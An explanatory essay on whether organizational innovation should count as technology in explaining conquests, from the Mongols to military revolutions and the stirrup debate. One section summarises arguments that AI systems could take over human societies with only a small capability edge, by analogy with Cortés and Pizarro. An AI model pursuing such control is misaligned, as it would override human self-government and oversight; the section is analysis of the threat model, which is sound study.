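# Whether organizational innovation should count as technological superiority in explaining conquest

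## What is being asked, and why does the answer matter?

In the thirteenth century the Mongols, a nomadic people from the steppe north of China, built the largest contiguous empire in history. Chinggis Khan united their tribes in 1206, and by 1279 his grandson Khubilai had finished the conquest of China. Historians still discuss how so few beat so many. In *Ways of the World*, a Macmillan world-history textbook, Robert Strayer writes that China alone outnumbered the Mongols 100 to 1 and was far richer. He adds that the Mongols did not "enjoy any technological superiority over their many adversaries".

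Strayer allows for some luck, since China had already lost its north to another people, the Jurchen, and the Abbasid caliphate in Baghdad had shrunk to a fraction of its old size. But he mainly credits the army, which had better leaders, better organization and stricter discipline than its opponents. Nearly all Mongol men served in units of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and riders carried messages across the empire through relay stations about a day's ride apart. Many students have learned this account. According to Macmillan's preface to the third edition, instructors at over 600 colleges and universities had adopted the book and more than 275,000 students had used it. A version for American high schools, Strayer and Nelson's *Ways of the World for the AP World History Modern Course* (2023), is in its fifth edition.

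One could reply that an army with better units, faster messengers and firmer discipline did have better technology, just not in the form of physical objects. Whether that is right depends partly on whether the Mongols really lacked better weapons, horses and machines. It also depends on whether a way of grouping and commanding ten thousand riders counts as a technology, which is a question about the meaning of the word that historical facts alone cannot settle.

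### How good was Mongol equipment?

The population ratio was indeed about 100 to 1. According to *China under the Mongols*, a Shippensburg University course outline, some 120 million people lived in the two states that divided China around 1200, and estimates of the Mongol population run to about a million. But this ratio overstates the Chinese advantage in battle. Almost every Mongol man was a soldier, unlike the Chinese, and the two Chinese states did not fight together. The Mongols also conscripted the people they conquered, using nomads as cavalry and farmers in the infantry and artillery.

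Strayer's sentence about technology is less well supported. In *The Chinggis Exchange*, the historian Timothy May describes a composite bow with a range of well over 300 meters, and armor of overlapping plates that stopped arrows better than chain mail did. Each rider had three to five horses, so he could keep moving when one tired. World History Encyclopedia's *Mongol Warfare* makes a bolder claim, that Mongol bows shot twice as far as those of rival armies.

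Range probably explains less than it seems to. According to May, the riders usually shot from much closer, because arrows pierce armor better at short distances, and in one standard attack they shot their last arrow 40 to 50 meters from the enemy line. Horse archers had also threatened settled states for many centuries, since the time of the Scythians, without conquering on this scale. And the first enemies Chinggis Khan defeated were other steppe peoples, who rode and shot much as his own men did.

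Siege engines are harder to reconcile with the textbook. For decades the Mongols relied on the traction trebuchet, a lever that a crew pulls down with ropes, which could throw a fifty-kilogram stone about 150 meters. The counterweight trebuchet, which uses a falling box of rocks to swing the arm, could throw ninety kilograms almost 300 meters. Armies in Europe and the Middle East had it from the late twelfth century, but it reached East Asia only in the 1270s, when Muslim engineers in Mongol service brought it to Xiangyang, a city of the Song dynasty that ruled southern China. Xiangyang fell in 1273, and May thinks the machine most likely hastened the end of the dynasty. So in that campaign the Mongols had better technology than the defenders, in the most ordinary sense of the word.

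But the counterweight trebuchet came more than forty years after Chinggis Khan's death, when the Mongols already ruled northern China, Persia and the Rus' principalities, so it explains none of those conquests. The Mongols, who had not invented it, had it because they employed engineers from one end of Asia and could send them to the other. Strayer records movement in the other direction too, with some 1,000 Chinese artillery crews taking part in the invasion of Persia. His claim that the Mongols had no technological superiority fits the beginning of the conquests fairly well, but by the end they had the better machine because of the way they had organized their empire.

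### The basic terms

Equipment means the man-made objects used in war, such as weapons, harness, ships and radios, together with the know-how to make and operate them. An organizational innovation is a new way of grouping, commanding, training, supplying or coordinating people.

Muskets also provide a good example of an organizational innovation, which the American defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich describes in *Cavalry to Computer* (The National Interest, 1994). Guns that could pierce plate armor at a hundred meters came into use in the 1550s, but they took a long time to load. In the 1590s the Dutch drew up their men in long lines instead of the usual tight squares of pikemen. One rank fired and went back to reload while the next rank fired, which produced a nearly continuous stream of shot without a faster gun. Almost anyone could learn to use a musket quickly, but fighting in these lines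 took a great deal of drill.

Doctrine is an armed force's taught and shared rules for how its units fight together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Doctrine Publication 0-01, UK Defence Doctrine* defines it as the fundamental principles by which a state employs military force. The British Army's *Army Doctrine Publication Land Operations*, withdrawn in 2022, describes it more plainly as partly what soldiers learn and partly a set of beliefs about their profession. The Mongols had no such manuals, but they had shared tactics that worked in a similar way. In what May calls the chisel attack, waves of riders charged, shot several arrows, turned away before contact and returned to their own lines, and by changing horses they could keep this up for hours. Every man had to know when to shoot and when to turn. A new doctrine is one kind of organizational innovation because it coordinates people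 in a new way. Another kind is a new supply system, which can change an army without changing its doctrine.

Historians, economists and military theorists use the word "technology" in more than one way. The narrow definition covers only equipment, such as the Dutch musket. The broad definition covers any repeatable method of achieving a purpose, including ways of organizing people, such as the Dutch line. A commander's personal gift for reading a battle is not a technology even under the broad definition, because he cannot pass it on, whereas anyone can adopt the rule that ten men form a squad under one leader. Strayer credits the Mongols with better leadership, organization and discipline, and some of these may count as technology under the broad definition while others do not.

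Technological superiority is a lead in technology over an opponent, and its extent depends on whether technology is defined to include organization. Under the narrow definition, which excludes organization, the early Mongols had little or no technological superiority. Under the broad definition they had a good deal, and the more of their success Strayer attributes to organization, the greater that superiority becomes.

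### Three positions

One position, held by Strayer, is that organization is a cause separate from technology, which fits the narrow definition. The best evidence for it would be an army that kept beating a less organized one with the same equipment. Chinggis Khan's wars against his steppe neighbors somewhat resemble this. *Chinggis Khan and the Mongol Empire, ad 1206 to 1368* (2025), a chapter in *The Cambridge History of Strategy*, similarly emphasizes strategy and administration. It places the decisive change under Möngke, the grandson of Chinggis who ruled in the 1250s, when reforms allowed the Mongols to raise more men and supplies and they stopped worrying about overextending themselves. But the two causes are often hard to separate, as with a siege engine that reached China only because the Mongols ran an empire that could deliver it.

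Someone who thinks organization is a kind of technology can accept every fact in Strayer's account and still reject his sentence about superiority. On this view, a unit of ten men has a design, as a bow does, that people can learn, copy and improve. May reports that decimal units and many of the tactics had existed on the steppe for centuries and that Chinggis Khan refined them, which seems much like what a good bowmaker does with an inherited pattern. One objection is that this definition of technology may be too broad to explain anything. If every repeatable method is technology, then "the side with better technology won" comes close to "the side that was better at fighting won". The defender can answer that the broad definition still excludes many things, such as numbers, luck, individual talent and divisions among one's enemies, so the claim could still turn out false.

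The remaining position is that equipment and organization work in combination, so "which one caused the victory?" is a badly posed question. This is called complementarity, in which two factors together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone. Suppose a new gun or a new drill alone would make an army 10 percent more effective, but the two together make it 60 percent more effective. Forty points of that gain come from combining them, and no fact about the army determines how to divide those points between the gun and the drill.

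Krepinevich thinks there have been as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, meaning changes in the character of war that multiplied what armed forces could do, often by ten times or more. He holds that each required new technology, new military systems built from it, new ways of operating and new organization, and that none of these was sufficient alone. Much the same definition had circulated inside the Pentagon two years earlier, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992). Jeffrey Cooper reported in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs* that in the American debate that followed, almost everyone accepted that such revolutions involve more than new technology, but few agreed on which part has priority.

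Krepinevich does not quite follow his own rule that every element is necessary. He calls Germany's defeat of France in 1940 perhaps the clearest example of the importance of organizational innovation. He writes that the two sides' armored forces were roughly equal in size and quality and that both sides had modern aircraft and radios, yet Germany won in six weeks. He attributes the victory primarily to new operational concepts and an organization flexible enough to use them. It seems odd to give some elements most of the credit if all of them are necessary. He also writes that military revolutions let smaller powers substitute ideas and organization for material resources, but elements that work only together cannot substitute for one another.

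The tension eases if we separate what a victory required from what differed between the winner and the loser. Germany's victory in 1940 required tanks, since the Germans could not have made their breakthrough without them. But France had tanks too, so on Krepinevich's facts tanks cannot explain why Germany won and France lost. Complementarity means we cannot divide the credit into shares, but we can still compare two armies that had the same equipment and used it differently. A good part of the disagreement between the three positions depends on how often such pairs occur.

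### The connection with AI takeover

AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over human societies against the will of their people. A capability edge is one side's lead over its opponents in any ability, such as weaponry, planning or persuasion. Writers on AI takeover study past conquests to learn how large an edge a takeover would need, and of what kind. If armies have conquered much larger societies without a technological lead, then perhaps an AI system would not need one either.

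The best-known argument of this kind, Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), claims that a small lead can be enough, which is weaker than saying that no lead is necessary. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, looks at the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru and the Portuguese seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. He concludes that a small force can sometimes win with technology and cunning that are better "but not that much better", and that an AI might do the same without any new physical technologies. He was writing against people who expect no single AI project to get far enough ahead of the others. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) paraphrases their view that progress spreads among many projects and that coalitions form to offset the leader's technological advantage. Under the narrow definition,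 that advantage would consist of better machines. Under the broad one, it would also include a better way of getting many agents to act together.

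## Do historians and theorists count organization as technology?

Writers who want to know why societies grow rich, or why one part of the world conquered the others, often count a way of organizing people as a technology. Those who want to know how new weapons changed warfare usually do not. There are exceptions, and a few authors define technology one way and then use the word another way in their arguments.

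### Machines made of people

The American historian Lewis Mumford held one of the broadest views of technology. In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967) he argued that the first complicated machine in history was the labor force that built the Egyptian pyramids, which he called the megamachine. Many thousands of people, each with a narrow task, followed orders that passed from the king through scribes and overseers. The builders had copper tools, sledges and ramps but no pulleys, so organization had to supply the power and precision that a later builder would get from a crane. Mumford meant this literally. He used an engineer's definition of a machine, a set of specialized parts that work together under human control to use energy and perform work, and argued that the labor force met it in full. He thought an army was a machine in the same sense.

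In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" to mean every method, in any field, that people have reached by reasoning and that is the most efficient of its time. The term covers administration as well as machines, and Ellul held that an army owes its power to the technique of organization at least as much as to its weapons. The French word is closer to "method" than to "technology", so his usage is less surprising than the English title suggests. He needed a broad term because he was writing about a habit of mind, the search for the most efficient way of doing everything, which he found in offices and police forces as well as in factories.

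In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur defined a technology as a means to fulfill a human purpose, which includes both an oil refinery and a method for sorting a list. He acknowledged that legal codes and monetary systems also serve purposes, yet few people would call them technologies. He thought this was because we expect a technology to exploit a physical effect, as a radio exploits electromagnetic waves, whereas money and law exploit regularities in how people behave. He was willing to treat them as systems of much the same kind. Arthur wanted to explain how new technologies arise, and his answer, that people mostly build them by combining older ones, applies about as well to a payment system as to a jet engine.

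Mumford, Ellul and Arthur could define technology broadly with few problems because they were not comparing two opponents. Someone who wants to say which of two armies had the better technology needs a definition that makes clear what does not count as technology.

### Recipes and the division of work

Economists have a more careful version of the broad definition, which calls organization a technology but gives it a separate name, "social technology". The term is older than their use of it. Around 1900 Charles Henderson, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used it for the applied side of sociology, the study of how to organize charities, schools and other bodies to do some good. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper used it for practical knowledge about designing and repairing institutions, which he thought reformers should apply one small change at a time so that they could see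 what went wrong. Both meant a body of knowledge, something like engineering.

Richard Nelson, an economist at Columbia University, mostly uses "social technology" for the ways of working themselves, an idea he developed with Bhaven Sampat in 2001. Economists usually think of a technology as a set of steps that produce a result, like a recipe, together with the ingredients and equipment the steps call for. But many activities involve several people, and a recipe doesn't specify who does what or how they coordinate. In *What Makes an Economy Productive and Progressive?*, Nelson therefore calls the recipe part of an activity its "physical" technology, and the way people divide and coordinate the work its "social" technology. He calls the second a technology because people use it to accomplish something, and social because it involves the actions, or expected actions, of more than one person.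 He argues that nearly every economic activity uses both kinds, and that its productivity depends on both.

Nelson's standard example of a social technology is the M-form, or multi-division firm. Such a company has separate divisions, each responsible for its own product or region, under a head office that monitors their results and decides where the money goes. In *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, Nelson compares the M-form with the open-hearth method of making steel. Running an M-form firm requires dividing responsibility between layers of managers in this way, much as the open-hearth method requires an open-hearth furnace.

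Nelson also sets a condition that matters for armies. For competition to favor one way of doing things over another, an organization must be able to keep the method in roughly its present form and reproduce it in new units. It helps if others can copy it too. A method that changes every time someone uses it cannot spread because it works, since by then it is a different method. So a social technology in his sense needs a fair amount of routine, which is another reason to leave out a commander's personal gifts. (He thinks social technologies meet this condition less well than physical ones, and therefore improve more slowly.)

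Nelson writes that physical and social technologies mix in many activities in a way that nobody can easily separate, and he gives mass production as an example. An assembly line consists of machines and a plan for which worker does which small task, and in what order. The trebuchets in the Mongol wars are an older example. The traction type worked only if its crew pulled together, so it depended on both carpentry and drill. When engineers replaced the crew with a counterweight, they replaced a social technology, by Nelson's definitions, with a physical one.

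Nelson wanted the concept because he thought his colleagues were using the word "institutions" as a placeholder for whatever makes some countries richer than others. He describes two 2004 articles in the same economics journal. One attributed most of the difference in income between countries to the quality of their institutions, while the other gave the main credit to education and found that institutions mattered little. But "institutions" meant property rights and the rule of law in the first article, and whether a government was democratic or autocratic in the second. Nelson thought the two sides were talking past each other. Military historians talk past each other in the same way about "technology".

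### Historians who keep technology material

Historians of technology have moved toward narrower definitions. Charles Singer and his fellow editors began their *History of Technology* in 1954 by defining technology very broadly, as how people do or make things. *A SHOT Dilemma* (Roland 2024), whose title refers to the Society for the History of Technology, recounts how later scholars in the field rejected this definition and quotes two replacements. Pamela Long and Robert Post define technology as the methods by which a social group provides itself with the material objects of its civilization. Eric Schatzberg defines it as the set of practices that people use to transform the material world, including those of making and using material things. Alex Roland, a military historian at Duke University, teaches his students that technology means applying force through a machine or tool, with some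 technique, to alter the material world for human purposes.

These definitions all involve the material world. Roland complains that people now speak of the technology of governance, of law, of enchantment and even of kindness, and he quotes a newspaper columnist who called religion a social technology. Schatzberg dismisses as pretense the academic fashion of calling bureaucratic methods "technologies of power." Part of the worry is professional, since a society for the history of technology has no particular subject if any method can be a technology. Still, Roland does not want the society to adopt an official definition, because he thinks it would split the members and would not change how anyone else talks.

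A material definition of technology can still include some practices, but Schatzberg, Long and Post, and Roland draw the boundary in different places. Schatzberg's wording covers practices of using material things, so it seems to include the Dutch musket drill of the 1590s, which was meant to make muskets more effective. It would exclude a rule about how many companies make up a regiment. Long and Post's wording concerns how people supply themselves with objects, which includes gunmaking but not drill. Roland's includes technique, so the drill might qualify, but when he writes about war he lists tactics and training separately from technology.

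Roland (2009) has to distinguish technology from strategy, tactics, communication, logistics and training, because he argues in *War and Technology* that technology is "the most important agent of change in warfare" throughout recorded history and that the others are timeless. He supports this with a thought experiment in which Alexander the Great and the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu are revived and put in charge of the coalition forces in Afghanistan in 2008. They would understand surprise, terrain, maneuver and concentration of force, as successful commanders always have, but aircraft, satellites, missiles and computers would baffle them. A sergeant on their operations staff could use these resources better than they could.

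The comparison is not quite even. Roland is right that every army has had some form of organization and training, but every army has also had weapons. If we ask about particular weapons, we should also ask about particular forms of organization, and those have changed a great deal. Krepinevich in The National Interest, for instance, dates the self-sufficient division, a formation that could march and fight on its own, to the late eighteenth century. Alexander never commanded a division or had a modern operations staff, with its sergeants and division of labor, and he would have to learn what such a staff does before he could give it useful orders. The thought experiment shows that warfare has changed in ways a brilliant ancient general could not guess, but not that all of those changes were in equipment.

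Roland claims that equipment changes the conduct of war more than any other factor does, but not that technology decides wars. He says that it "presides in warfare, but it does not rule", and he names training, morale, numbers, will and politics among the things that affected the outcome in Iraq. His claim could be wrong only if equipment is one factor among several. If technology included organization and training, the claim would be much easier to defend, and we would learn much less from it.

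*Technology and War*, an earlier essay by Roland, discusses another scheme that treats technology as a separate category. In *A Study of War* (1942), Quincy Wright, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, divided the history of war into four stages and gave each a main driving force and an academic discipline that explains it. Animals fight from instinct, which psychology explains. Primitive peoples fight to hold their societies together, which sociology explains. Civilized states fight because of their relations with one another, which international law explains. Since about 1500, technology has been the dominant force. Wright then added that modern wars also have political, economic, cultural and religious causes, and Roland thinks he never reconciled this with his own table. Wright needed separate categories because he was recruiting separate university departments, and the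 categories fit the departments better than the wars.

### Weapons as the cause of organization

J.F.C. Fuller, a British officer who planned tank operations in the First World War, made the most extreme claim for equipment. He wrote that the right weapons, if only one could find them, make up 99 percent of victory, while strategy, command, courage, discipline, supply and organization make up the remaining one percent. He therefore defined technology very narrowly, as weapons alone, and he obviously meant the claim as advocacy, at a time when many generals still doubted the tank. His own plan of 1918 does not fit the claim very well, because although it called for better tanks, its main idea was about how to use them. Fast tanks would drive past the German front line and attack the headquarters behind it, so that the army would lose its command before it lost its men.

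The Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld begins *Technology and War* (1989) with a broad idea of technology. He says that behind the hardware is a kind of know-how, a way of looking at the world and dealing with its problems. That idea would not exclude a supply system or a chain of command. But he uses a narrower sense when he describes how technology affects armies. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA 1998), a defense think tank in Washington, quotes him as saying that military technology, together with infrastructure, logistics and communications, will "dictate for the most part" how armies organize, train and plan.

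This second usage follows from the claim he is making. He can say that technology dictates organization only if the two are distinct, because a cause has to be distinct from its effect. The same holds for the weaker claim that armies reorganize to suit their weapons, and for the opposite claim that organization determines which weapons an army gets. So a historian who studies how the two influence each other needs the narrow definition of technology, whatever he thinks the word ought to mean. Van Creveld's case also shows that an author may define the word one way and use it another way a few chapters later.

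### Why Hoffman and Diamond draw the line differently

The economic historian Philip Hoffman explicitly counts organization as technology. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), he notes that Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land by 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had hardly begun, and 84 percent by 1914. He attributes this to what he calls the gunpowder technology, which includes firearms, artillery, armed ships, fortresses that could withstand bombardment, and older weapons that soldiers used alongside guns, such as swords, lances and pikes. It also includes tactics and organization: how to turn crews and soldiers into a fighting force, supply them efficiently, and make them act quickly and with discipline under fire.

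Hoffman says he made the term this broad on purpose, because it has to cover "everything that made victory more likely, from weapons to training and administration". He writes that looking only at weapons would be like studying the effects of computers by considering the hardware and ignoring software and the Internet. He adds that the parts complemented one another and kept changing. For example, pikes protected musketeers from cavalry until bayonets made pikes unnecessary, and by the early eighteenth century pikes had disappeared.

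Hoffman applies his definition in his accounts of particular conquests. When the Portuguese captured Malacca, a port on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, the defenders outnumbered them by nearly twenty to one. The Portuguese landed from ships, turned back war elephants with their pikes, and immediately built a European-style fortress. Pizarro had 167 men when he surprised and crushed an Inca imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000. Hoffman thinks Pizarro's greatest advantage was the swords and lances of his horsemen, along with the discipline and experience of his troops, more than half of whom had probably fought Native Americans before. Hoffman counts the discipline and experience as part of the technology, whereas the narrow definition would include only the weapons.

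Hoffman counts as technology the things an army can improve by spending money and gaining experience. Read literally, his phrase "everything that made victory more likely" would also include luck, allies and smallpox, but he treats epidemics and divisions among the native peoples as separate causes that helped the Europeans in some places. His theory needs this narrower category. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* compares European politics to a winner-take-all tournament, in which rulers spent heavily on war because the prizes were large and spending raised the odds of winning. In *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, a Caltech interview about the book, he explains that war let rulers try out new weapons, ships and tactics and learn from their mistakes, so the more they spent, the faster they improved. Neighbors who fought one another could then copy whatever worked.

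Hoffman's model does not distinguish cannons from military drill. Both improve through use, and rulers pay for both out of the same taxes, so a single variable can represent them. The model therefore cannot be used to determine whether Europe's lead was mainly in guns or mainly in discipline. Hoffman does not need to know that, since he wants to explain why European rulers kept improving both while other rulers did so less.

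He does not always use the broad sense, however. In the paper on the tournament he remarks that the technology originated in China, which is true of gunpowder and guns but not of the Dutch drill or the Portuguese fortress. The remark is true only if "technology" there means equipment.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer and biologist Jared Diamond lists the political organization of states separately from military technology, in which he includes horses. Among the immediate reasons why Pizarro captured the Inca emperor and not the other way round, he names military technology based on guns, steel weapons and horses. He then names infectious diseases, European ships, the centralized political organization of European states, and writing.

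The difference makes sense given whom each author compares. Diamond compares peoples of Eurasia with peoples of the Americas, Australia and other places, and wants to trace each advantage back to one remote cause, the supply of domesticable plants and animals. Farming led to dense populations, which led by separate paths to crowd diseases, to kings and officials, and to specialist toolmakers. A single heading for all of these would hide the separate paths. Hoffman compares Europeans with the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans and South Asians, who had the same immunity to disease and early access to the same weapons. Since basic equipment does not distinguish these societies, he needs a category that also covers how well each of them used and improved it.

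### Military revolutions and military "software"

Krepinevich's scheme has four elements: technological change, systems development, new ways of fighting, and new organizations. He uses "technology" narrowly, for an underlying advance such as the internal combustion engine or the rifled barrel. The tank or rifle that engineers build from it belongs to systems development. In the Artillery Revolution of the fifteenth century, for example, gunmakers lengthened the barrels and reduced the cost of the iron, and powder makers learned to make more powerful powder. Armies then formed siege trains, standing units that brought the guns to fortresses and used them.

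Krepinevich's main lesson depends on separating technology from tactics and organization. He says that in the cases he reviews, all the major armed forces got access to the new technologies fairly quickly, and those that fell behind did so mostly because they failed to develop new ways of fighting and new organizations. In the American Civil War, both sides had rifled muskets, and generals who kept to Napoleonic tactics exposed their men to slaughter at Fredericksburg and Gettysburg. If technology included tactics, it would no longer be true that everyone had the technology, and the lesson would not hold.

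Krepinevich was also writing for people who had decisions to make. In a CSBA publication, the official who commissioned his assessment around the beginning of 1991 recalls wanting to know whether Soviet theorists were right to predict that new technology would transform warfare. If they were, senior defense officials would face new management questions. Officials managing such a change need to see organization as a separate item, because buying the equipment will not reorganize the forces that use it.

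The name of the idea changed in the same direction. Kievit and Metz explain that the early studies, following the Soviet ones, used the term "military technical revolution". This soon gave way to "revolution in military affairs", which they describe as more holistic. By the mid-1990s most analysts defined it by the same four elements as Krepinevich. So when analysts came to believe that organization mattered more than they had first supposed, they dropped the word "technical" and kept organization as a separate element, rather than broadening "technical" to include it. Scholars of military change still often treat technology and organization as separate. E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion*, a survey of the field, cites Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff for the view that major military change occurs when technological innovation converges with a restructuring of organizations.

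Emily Goldman, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread between countries, also separates technology from ideas. The book she edited with Leslie Eliason in 2003 is titled *The Diffusion of Military Technology and Ideas*, and in the debate around it, weapons are "hardware" and ways of thinking and fighting are "software". One reviewer, William Astore, concluded from the book that software, in which he includes "robust but flexible habits of mind", often matters more to military effectiveness than hardware does. Goldman's 2006 article, *Cultural foundations of military diffusion*, again refers to "technologies and ideas". She writes that in periods of innovation the institutions and practices of war have adapted to technological opportunities and to social and political developments.

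Hoffman and Goldman both use the metaphor of hardware and software, but for opposite purposes. Hoffman says that organization is part of military technology, just as software is part of computing. In Goldman's title, "technology" refers only to the hardware, and "ideas" refers to the rest. She wants to know why countries adopt and adapt foreign innovations so differently. A country might adopt a rifle more easily than a habit of command, so she needs to distinguish between the two. In his review of the book, Stephen Biddle (2004) points out that her question has wider importance because realists expect all states to converge on the best practice. Realists see competition between states as the key to international politics, and they expect convergence most of all in military matters, where the penalties for falling behind are the most severe.

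Some writers on military innovation don't separate organization from technology. In a dissertation at Arizona State University, Sickler proposes a "technology triad" of doctrine, materiel and what Sickler calls martial knowledge. This broad definition responds to the practical problem that armed forces seem unable to make their technology serve their strategic goals. If the cause is a mismatch between what an army buys and how it thinks about fighting, it makes sense to study both as a single system.

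### What competition selects

The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses "technology" to include techniques and institutions that people designed for some function, as well as physical artifacts. He begins a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society, by asking what "technology" means in debates about it. Dafoe thinks the idea deserves a better hearing, though most scholars use the phrase as an accusation and Roland calls the idea a red herring because people can always resist the forces around them.

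He then proposes a mechanism, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. States and firms compete, and those that adopt more effective tools and institutions tend to defeat, absorb or outgrow the others, some of which survive by copying them. Over time the surviving societies become more alike in the respects that matter for winning, even if nobody wanted that result. People still choose, but competition limits which choices a society can survive. Dafoe adds that the answer depends on the scale of the analysis. Personalities and politics are usually conspicuous in the history of one invention over ten years, while the pressure of competition is easier to see across many states and several centuries. So historians who find choice everywhere and theorists who find necessity may both be right about the cases they study.

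Competition of this kind selects armies by their results, which depend on both equipment and organization. One of Roland's examples shows this, although he uses it to argue against determinism. When war chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states from Egypt to Mesopotamia either adopted them or ceased to compete. The adopters built large chariot corps with supply and maintenance trains, without which the chariots would presumably have been of little use. Chariots then lost their dominance within a century of the battle of Kadesh in 1275 BCE. Roland lists several possible reasons, including iron weapons, the cost of horses and a change in infantry tactics, and the evidence does not settle which was right. Iron weapons would be a case of better equipment defeating the chariot and infantry tactics a case of better organization, but selection would have worked the same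 way in either case.

This gives the broad definition a firmer basis than a choice of words. If competition favors any method that people can repeat, pass on and use to win, then someone studying long-run change has reason to group all such methods together, and Nelson's requirement of routine limits which ones qualify. But this mechanism is not evidence that a particular method caused a particular victory, because winners also have luck, larger populations and weak neighbors. A historian of one war has to account for these other causes, which a theorist of selection can ignore over a thousand years.

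### The definitions compared

Two authors who define technology differently can agree on what happened in a war and still disagree about whether technology explains it. Hoffman's finding that the gunpowder technology gave Europe its empires only partly supports Roland's thesis that technology drives change in warfare, because some of Hoffman's evidence concerns discipline and training, which Roland would not count as technology.

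In most of these works, the definition of technology depends on the question the author is asking. Authors who explain a long-run outcome, such as growth or conquest, can count organization as technology. Those who ask how equipment and organization affect each other, or which of them an army lacks, have to separate the two. The question does not fully determine the definition, however. Roland is partly defending the boundaries of a discipline, Fuller was arguing for tanks, and van Creveld moves between a broad definition and a narrower one.

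| Author | What "technology" covers | Does organization count? | What the author needed the definition for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumford | Machines, including those whose parts are people | Yes | To trace the machine age back to the first kings |
| Ellul | Any rationally chosen, most efficient method ("technique") | Yes | To describe the spread of efficiency into every part of life |
| Arthur | Any means to a human purpose | Yes, with some hesitation | To explain how new technologies arise from old ones |
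| Nelson and Sampat | "Physical" recipes and "social" ways of dividing and coordinating work | Yes, under its own name | To explain why some economies are more productive |
| Roland | Tools and techniques that alter the material world | No | To argue that technology changes warfare more than anything else does |
| Fuller | Weapons | No | To persuade soldiers that the right weapon decides wars |
| Van Creveld | Know-how in general, but mostly equipment and infrastructure when he discusses its effects | In principle yes, in use mostly no | To show how technology shapes the way armies organize and fight |
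| Hoffman | Weapons, ships and forts, with tactics, supply, training and administration | Yes | To have one thing that rulers improved by spending on war |
| Diamond | Guns, steel, horses and ships | No, he lists political organization separately | To trace each Eurasian advantage back to geography |
| Krepinevich | Underlying technical advances, apart even from the weapons built on them | No, it is a separate element | To warn officials that new technology alone is not enough |
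| Goldman | Military "hardware" | No, it belongs with "ideas" or "software" | To explain why countries adopt foreign innovations differently |
| Dafoe | Artifacts, techniques and institutions designed for a function | Yes | To explain how competition pushes societies down similar paths |

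## Did the stirrup decide anything by itself?

A stirrup, a wood or metal foothold that hangs from the saddle, counts as technology under both the narrow definition and the broad one. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup made the medieval knight possible, and that the cost of keeping knights produced feudal society.

Historians of White's generation used "feudal society" to mean a hierarchy of lords and warriors. Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, describes how a lord granted land to a warrior, who swore loyalty and came when called, usually with his own horse and armor. Many historians now doubt that "feudalism" was ever one system, but few doubt that western Europe developed a class of mounted, landed warriors. White wanted to explain how that class arose.

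### White's argument, step by step

White's opening sentence, quoted in a University of Houston series on machines, divides the history of the horse in battle into three periods: the charioteer, the rider who clings on with his knees, and the rider with stirrups.

A rider without a proper saddle sits with his legs hanging down and little to hold him in place. Xenophon, a Greek soldier of the fourth century BC, advised such riders to grip with the upper thighs and hold on to the mane. If the rider swings a sword to one side and misses, he can easily fall that way. If he drives a spear into something solid, the impact pushes him toward the horse's tail. A saddle with a raised front (the pommel) and a raised back (the cantle) stops him sliding forward or backward, and stirrups let him brace against a fall to the side.

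White thought that these supports together made horse and rider into one body. The rider could then clamp his lance between his upper arm and ribs, in the "couched" position, and let the horse's speed drive it. White wrote, "The fighter's hand no longer delivered the blow: it merely guided it." Historians call this way of fighting mounted shock combat.

In Hemming's summary, White next argued that Charles Martel, who led the Franks in what is now France and western Germany, saw the possibilities of the stirrup in the 730s, before others did, and shifted his army from infantry to cavalry. Warhorses need a great deal of land, so he gave his warriors estates on which to raise them. White held that Martel's successors spread this practice, and the stirrup, across much of Europe.

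Most of this chain predates White. Gans (2002) traces it to the German legal historian Heinrich Brunner, who proposed in 1887 that feudalism grew out of the Franks' move to mounted warfare. Brunner thought that Muslim invaders from Spain had forced the change, and that Charles Martel seized Church lands to pay for horsemen. White doubted that the invasion was a large enough threat to explain such a risky step. According to Sloan's *The Stirrup Controversy* (1994), White kept all of Brunner's theory "save its keystone" and replaced the invasion with the stirrup as the cause of the change.

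White's account holds only if the stirrup made the lance much more effective, the Franks had it in the 730s, and cavalry equipped with it led to land grants rather than some other way of paying soldiers.

### How hard can a rider hit without stirrups?

At a given speed, a moving body's energy is proportional to its mass, so the energy of a lance blow depends heavily on whether the horse's mass is behind the lance. *Knights In Shining Armour* (Whelan, Knight and colleagues, 2021), a calculation by physics students at the University of Leicester, treated a 450 kg horse, an 80 kg rider, 29.3 kg of armor and a 10 kg lance as a single mass moving at 13.4 meters per second. The result was a blow of 53 kilojoules, about all the energy such a mass carries at that speed. Counting only the rider, armor and lance would give about 11 kilojoules. The students say their result is likely inflated. They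 also assumed a lance rest, a bracket that locks the lance to the breastplate, which knights did not have until centuries after Charles Martel.

People who joust disagree with the single-mass picture. Drawing on experience that began in 1983, Alvarez (2006) writes in *Saddle, Lance and Stirrup* that horse, rider and lance separate at the moment of impact. The recoil travels from the hand and armpit through the rider's back into his seat and legs, so his body absorbs shock between the lance and the horse. A bigger horse therefore does not hit much harder, though a bigger rider usually does. The cantle takes most of the backward push, and the impact tends to pull the feet up and out of the stirrups.

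Alvarez tested this on a training target he had built, a wooden frame of about 91 kg with plywood shields at the height of a mounted man's shield. The rider had to knock it flat at a canter without losing his lance or his seat. Alvarez did so with and without stirrups, and noticed no real loss of force without them. He also knocked it over bareback, although he slid backward somewhat. He took no measurements, so the test shows only that each blow was hard enough to topple the frame. In a later note, Alvarez insisted that stirrups do help in a charge, but that the saddle helps more.

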